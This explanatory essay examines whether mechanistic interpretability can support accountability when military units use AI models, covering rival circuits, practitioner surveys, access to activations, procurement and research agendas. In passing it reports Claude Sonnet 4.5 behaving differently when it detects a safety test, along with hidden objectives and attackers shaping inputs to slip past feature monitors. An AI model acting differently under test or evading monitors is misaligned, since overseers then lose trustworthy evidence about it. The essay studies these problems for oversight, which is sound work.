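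Stricter tests might help rule out competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or give causal evidence for leaving a part out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation. They also found that networks trained on several functions at once had fewer competing explanations than networks trained on one, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

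These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to one. A language model accepts far more inputs, so two rival explanations are more likely to predict different results for some of them, and testing those inputs could rule one out. But a language model also has far more parts from which a rival explanation could be built. When the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

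In the Dallas example, replacing Texas with California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which rules out pure memorisation. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the replacement should have made no difference. The test doesn't show that the model used only the two-step path, and the graph contains both that path and a memorised one. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths for almost every prompt they studied, so an answer may have several reasons at once.

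### What an investigator can put in the record

Méloux and colleagues also consider the practical option of judging an explanation by whether it supports correct predictions and successful interventions, even if other explanations would do equally well. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix a fault. A compliance officer has a harder problem if the record will be used to assign blame, because two experts could examine the same model and present different circuits that both passed their tests.

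Her record will be easier to defend if it separates what happened in a test from what an expert thinks it means. The table gives invented findings for the grain depot.

| Finding in the record | How someone else can check it | What a rival circuit would change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning mentioned silos and a rail spur | Read the stored text | Nothing, but the finding doesn't establish a cause |
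| Without the caption, the answer changed in 19 of 20 runs | Rerun the same version of the model | Nothing |
| Suppressing the features labelled "place name" changed the answer | Repeat the test with access to the weights | The result would stand, but the label might be wrong |
| The model inferred "grain" from the place name and ignored the image | Test it against other explanations | Possibly the whole finding |

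The second finding is the best supported of the four. Researchers need no interpretability tools to reach it, though such tools might give them the idea of removing the caption. The third finding could matter if researchers couldn't remove the caption, or if removing it changed too much else, for example because the same sentence also gave the date.

People will most want the last finding, because it reads like a reason for the model's answer. To support it, the investigator would have to record which alternative explanations she tested and which she couldn't rule out. She should also report the tests that failed, how many layers she tried before she found an effect, and how much of the computation the graph left unexplained. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the explanation survived repeated attempts to refute it or was just the first one that seemed to fit.

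The developer may be the only party able to run the internal tests, and it has an interest in the result. A second team could check that result by training its own replacement model and labelling the features without seeing the first team's labels. The two teams might well draw different circuits, but if both found that the caption had changed the answer, the unit would have good reason to stop giving the model unverified captions.

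## What practitioners and researchers say stands in the way

Few organisations could commission an investigation of that kind. In interviews and surveys, people who work with AI explanations describe more basic obstacles, which are that they don't know what counts as an explanation, how to check one, or who on their staff could produce one. Customers of frontier models also usually lack access to activations, and researchers disagree about how much anyone could learn from them.

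### Reports from practice

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts in Europe about explainability under the EU's AI Act. They had contacted 50 people, whom they found through personal contacts, online searches and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Between December 2024 and March 2025, two researchers attended each video call and asked the same questions, with some room to follow up on answers. They then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

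The eight had between 5 and 20 years of experience. They were a legal researcher, a data engineer, two consultants, an account executive, the head of a small AI company and two scientists who study explainable AI.

Participants complained that the industry has no standard definition of explainability, and most thought an explanation should depend on who needs it. One called SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, "too technical for most end-users". Three said many organisations lack the staff to use such tools properly. Two said making a model more interpretable makes it less accurate.

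Several participants blamed the Act for not specifying what compliance requires. They feared that companies would adopt "easy but ineffective solutions" to satisfy it. They asked for rules suited to each sector and for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a product under a regulator's supervision.

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed eight people, which is enough to show that an obstacle exists but not how common it is. Even if the eight had been a random sample and had all agreed on some point, the share of all such experts who agree could plausibly be as low as 63%. The sample was not random, and people who accept an interview about explainability may care about it more than those who decline. Only one participant was a legal expert, and none had the job of accepting or rejecting a system's outputs. The Act's high-risk duties didn't yet apply, so participants were partly predicting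 problems with compliance.

Moshkovitz and colleagues found some of the same problems when they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and fifteen had trouble explaining results to end users. Eight had either assumed their explanations were faithful or not tested whether they were. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (18) or popular (16) than because rigorous research supported it (10).

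Only three of the 34 used explanations to comply with regulations, while 20 wanted to increase trust. Increasing trust is a questionable goal for oversight because, as Bansal and colleagues found, an explanation can also make people accept more wrong answers.

Most respondents found the methods helpful, 15 significantly and 11 moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. Earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they have misunderstood.

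### Research that stops short of the user

Researchers have little professional incentive to solve these problems, according to Orgad and colleagues. Conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring a practical application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

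That figure is a poor estimate for the whole field. It is pushed up by counting a paper if even one reviewer was dissatisfied. But people who submit to such a workshop are presumably trying to be practical, so the share could be higher elsewhere.

Simplified test setups are another barrier. Many mechanistic studies of language models examine how a model predicts one next token, while an intelligence report contains hundreds or thousands of tokens. Users of these methods also need a deep understanding of model internals and specialised software, the kind of expertise that Dhaini and colleagues' participants found lacking. People outside the field therefore rarely adopt the methods, especially when simpler ones exist.

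Orgad and colleagues want researchers to state who could act on a finding and what that person could do with it. They distinguish five audiences.

| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; ways to change behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy AI | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
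| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the reasoning; improve workflows | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust behaviour | A broad rationale in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The analyst with the satellite image belongs to two of these audiences, as an end user who has to accept or reject "grain depot" and as an expert who knows what silos look like from above. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what current circuit-finding methods produce. The analyst couldn't use such a finding until someone translated it into a statement about the image or its caption. Orgad and colleagues call this kind of translation a critical bottleneck.

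A compliance officer fits the table less well. Summaries of the whole system would help her decide whether a unit should use a model, but after an incident she has to account for a single output.

### Text without activations

Most interpretability methods require a model's weights and activations. A customer who uses a frontier model through an interface sends and receives text, while the activations stay on the computers that run the model.

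A developer could send the activations too, but the files would be large. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each activation contains 8,000 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. Saving one activation per layer for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the answer itself.

Developers also have reasons to resist transparency. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, note that companies may do so to protect their intellectual property. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who learn which features a monitor tracks may be able to write inputs that don't activate those features.

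A developer could avoid releasing activations by running the tools itself and returning only the results. For example, it could run a probe for unsupported claims and attach a score to each sentence. An agency could measure how often the scores were wrong by submitting material with known errors. To train its own probe, the agency would need the developer to run the model on the agency's labelled examples and save the activations. If those examples were classified, the developer would have to do this on a classified network.

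Some developers don't show customers all the text that a model produces. According to the website Frontier Voices, ChatGPT displays summaries of the model's chain of thought instead of the original. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in October 2025 that if users saw the whole chain of thought, their feedback could influence it, and the model might learn to write reasoning that pleases them. OpenAI wants to keep some of the reasoning free of that pressure so that it remains useful evidence of how the model reached its answer. Pachocki called the approach "somewhat fragile".

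The policy may help OpenAI oversee its models, but it leaves customers with less evidence. One compromise would be to keep the full chain of thought in a sealed record that users couldn't rate and a compliance officer could open after an incident.

Anyone can also use an ordinary chat window to ask a model to explain its answer. Barez and colleagues consider this the main practical advantage of introspective interpretability, which studies how models can report on their own workings. But a model may repeat the kind of explanation people give in its training data, or change its explanation when the user rephrases the question. An operator could check for consistency by asking twice in different words, but two matching explanations could both be false.

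In several studies, models trained to describe themselves did so more faithfully. Barez and colleagues consider self-explanations best suited to suggesting hypotheses, choosing what to investigate and tailoring explanations to people's expertise. But they say a self-explanation can't establish that a model has no hidden objective.

Military customers don't necessarily have better access. According to Gupta's *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026), Claude won approval for use on the military's classified networks before any other AI model did. By Anthropic's account, the US military relies on it widely in analysis and operations. That approval doesn't in itself give a unit the right to inspect the model, and the software could still return only text. A compliance officer would have to check whether the contract lets her save activations, rerun an old version or bring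 in outside researchers.

### Research agreements and procurement

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government negotiate for better access. It proposes research agreements between AI companies, interpretability organisations and agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Teams would look for security weaknesses in systems intended for high-stakes use and apply interpretability tools to fix them. Government experts would contribute their knowledge of national security. A company could let them study its model's activations without giving them its weights.

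The memo also proposes that agencies prefer interpretable systems in high-stakes procurement and treat a lack of understanding as a cost. Suppose one vendor offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the first bid for the risks of opacity, the second becomes cheaper. But the agency has to justify the $2 million. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that its proposal requires a way to rank systems by interpretability, which is currently hard to define. It suggests that NIST, the US standards institute, could begin to develop measures.

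Sengupta and colleagues would go further and let buyers require vendors to show which internal circuits produced high-stakes decisions. They also warn that "explanation theater", compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence.

Their contract requirement could encourage the theatre they warn about. Researchers need hours to trace a short prompt and often fail, so a vendor might comply by presenting a few well-chosen successes. An agency would do better to require things it can check itself, such as complete logs, access to old model versions and measured error rates for any warnings.

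### How much understanding is attainable

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a company goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also expected that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have the equivalent of an MRI scan that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

His best argument was the speed of recent progress. He wrote that researchers could now trace a network's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year before. In one Anthropic experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a fault and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

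At the end of 2026, the goal still looks distant. Barez and colleagues wrote in November that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. According to Amodei, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

Researchers may not need to identify every concept to detect most problems, so the goal could be closer than that percentage implies. But it would be hard to prove they had reached it, because the field lacks widely accepted benchmarks and nobody can calculate what share of problems has been detected without a list of them all. Amodei himself opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

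Others doubt that researchers will ever understand models well enough to guarantee their safety. The Federation of American Scientists cites Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) as sceptics of interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but has since lowered his expectations. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post, quotes him as seeing no "realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give robust guarantees.

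A strong reason for doubt is that any description simple enough for people to understand leaves out some of what the network does. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can't easily estimate how much the missing part matters, because they don't understand the network.

This objection is a serious problem for guarantees but less so for partial checks. An introduction to Rob Wiblin's interview with Nanda, recorded in July 2025, suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help if other techniques filled the gaps. Taken literally, those figures mean the tool would miss 19% of the concepts in use. That might be acceptable for a warning system backed by other checks, but not for certifying that a model has no hidden goal.

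Nanda's team has changed its research accordingly, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team no longer aims for complete understanding, and it measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models that resemble the ones researchers expect in more powerful models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post about the change, advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and to design new ones only if those fail.

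In one of Nanda's examples, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test, which made the results harder to interpret. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness, so they could see how the model behaved without it. They didn't need to explain the whole mechanism. The result is useful to overseers, who may rely on such tests when deciding whether to trust a model.

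*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach rewards the wrong research. Interpretability methods take extra work, yet they have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. The research that performs best on the task survives, even if it teaches nobody how the model works. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that people can rarely predict what the most important breakthroughs will make possible. Before working out his theory of mechanics, for example, Newton could hardly have foreseen how it would change the world.

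The pragmatic approach suits operators, who need a reliable warning and don't have time to study its cause. The objection is more persuasive for compliance officers, because even with a probe that caught 95% of bad outputs, an investigator wouldn't know why the model had produced one of them.

An agency could also avoid models that nobody can explain. According to Orgad and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2019 that researchers abandon after-the-fact explanations and build inherently interpretable models. The rules of such a model are explicit and few enough for a person to follow without a separate explanation. The case for these models is strong in high-stakes work, because an explanation that is simpler than the model it describes must be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it may not know where.

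But researchers don't know how to build a large language model this way. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge this and say that after-the-fact methods are often the only ones available for such models, though they still prefer interpretable models where feasible. An agency could use a short list of rules to decide which reports need a second reviewer, but not to summarise four hundred pages.

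In an April 2026 article for *MIT Technology Review*, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz called for tools to "characterize, measure, and intervene in the intentions of AI agents before they act" (reprinted in the trade magazine Power Systems Design). He would combine mechanistic interpretability with methods from the neuroscience of intentions. Such tools could be valuable in war because a person who approves an action sees the proposal but not the goal behind it, and a system with the wrong goal could make many proposals that look reasonable.

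*Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*, a reply to Maoz, argues that a language model does not "decide" to target a school, even if people can describe its computations that way. It says theories of human intention may not apply to anything inside the model. The reply supports mechanistic interpretability but puts more weight on large public tests of how models behave under specified conditions.

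The Vals test on photographs of Minab is close to what the reply recommends, and it revealed errors without relying on a theory of intentions. But the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case shows that such tests are limited, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Researchers can look for the internal cause of that difference whether or not they call it an intention.

### Six research programmes compared

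Barez and colleagues divide interpretability research into six orientations and rate how soon each could have an impact, how well it scales and how well it would withstand a deceptive model.

| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Improve safety now without complete understanding | Short-term | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain completely how a model works | Long-term | Low | High |
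| Developmental | Explain how abilities form during training | Long-term | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape behaviour during training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Have software and AI agents do the analysis | Short-term | Medium | Low |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. No orientation rates high on both scalability and robustness to deception. Only ambitious research rates high on robustness, but its results come mainly from small, controlled settings. Training the replacement layers used in attribution graphs can take thousands of GPU hours, even for a model with 9 billion parameters.

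Robustness to deception matters less if the main danger is ordinary error. A pragmatic tool might have caught the chatbot's mistake in the Chinese ship case. But an agency worried that a model has a hidden goal, or that an adversary has tampered with it, can't rely on such a tool alone.

Automation could reduce the work that detailed analysis requires. In one approach, AI agents choose interpretability tools, run experiments on a model and report what they find. But Barez and colleagues cite a study in which current tools for reading activations gave such agents no clear advantage. Automated analysis can also repeat the same mistake across every feature it examines, and people may trust a long report too much because it is full of test results. Barez and colleagues recommend that human experts check a random sample of the explanations, such as 5%.

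Some practitioners and researchers consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no circuit for deception, there could still be one in the other 70%. They could also examine the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to bad behaviour and miss another relevant feature that has a harmless label.

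Even careful explanations may need revision. In 2023 researchers published an account of how neural networks learn group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation.

Barez and colleagues therefore want every report to state how much of the model the researchers examined and to limit its conclusions accordingly. For example, researchers could report finding no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, but they shouldn't claim that none exists. They should also test the model's behaviour, including with inputs designed to make it fail.

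Barez and colleagues would let developers of most AI services release a model that meets well-defined practical safety standards, even if nobody fully understands it. They make an exception for special cases such as high-stakes domains. Military targeting would presumably qualify, so an agency that wants to use a frontier model for it has to decide what evidence short of a complete explanation it will accept.
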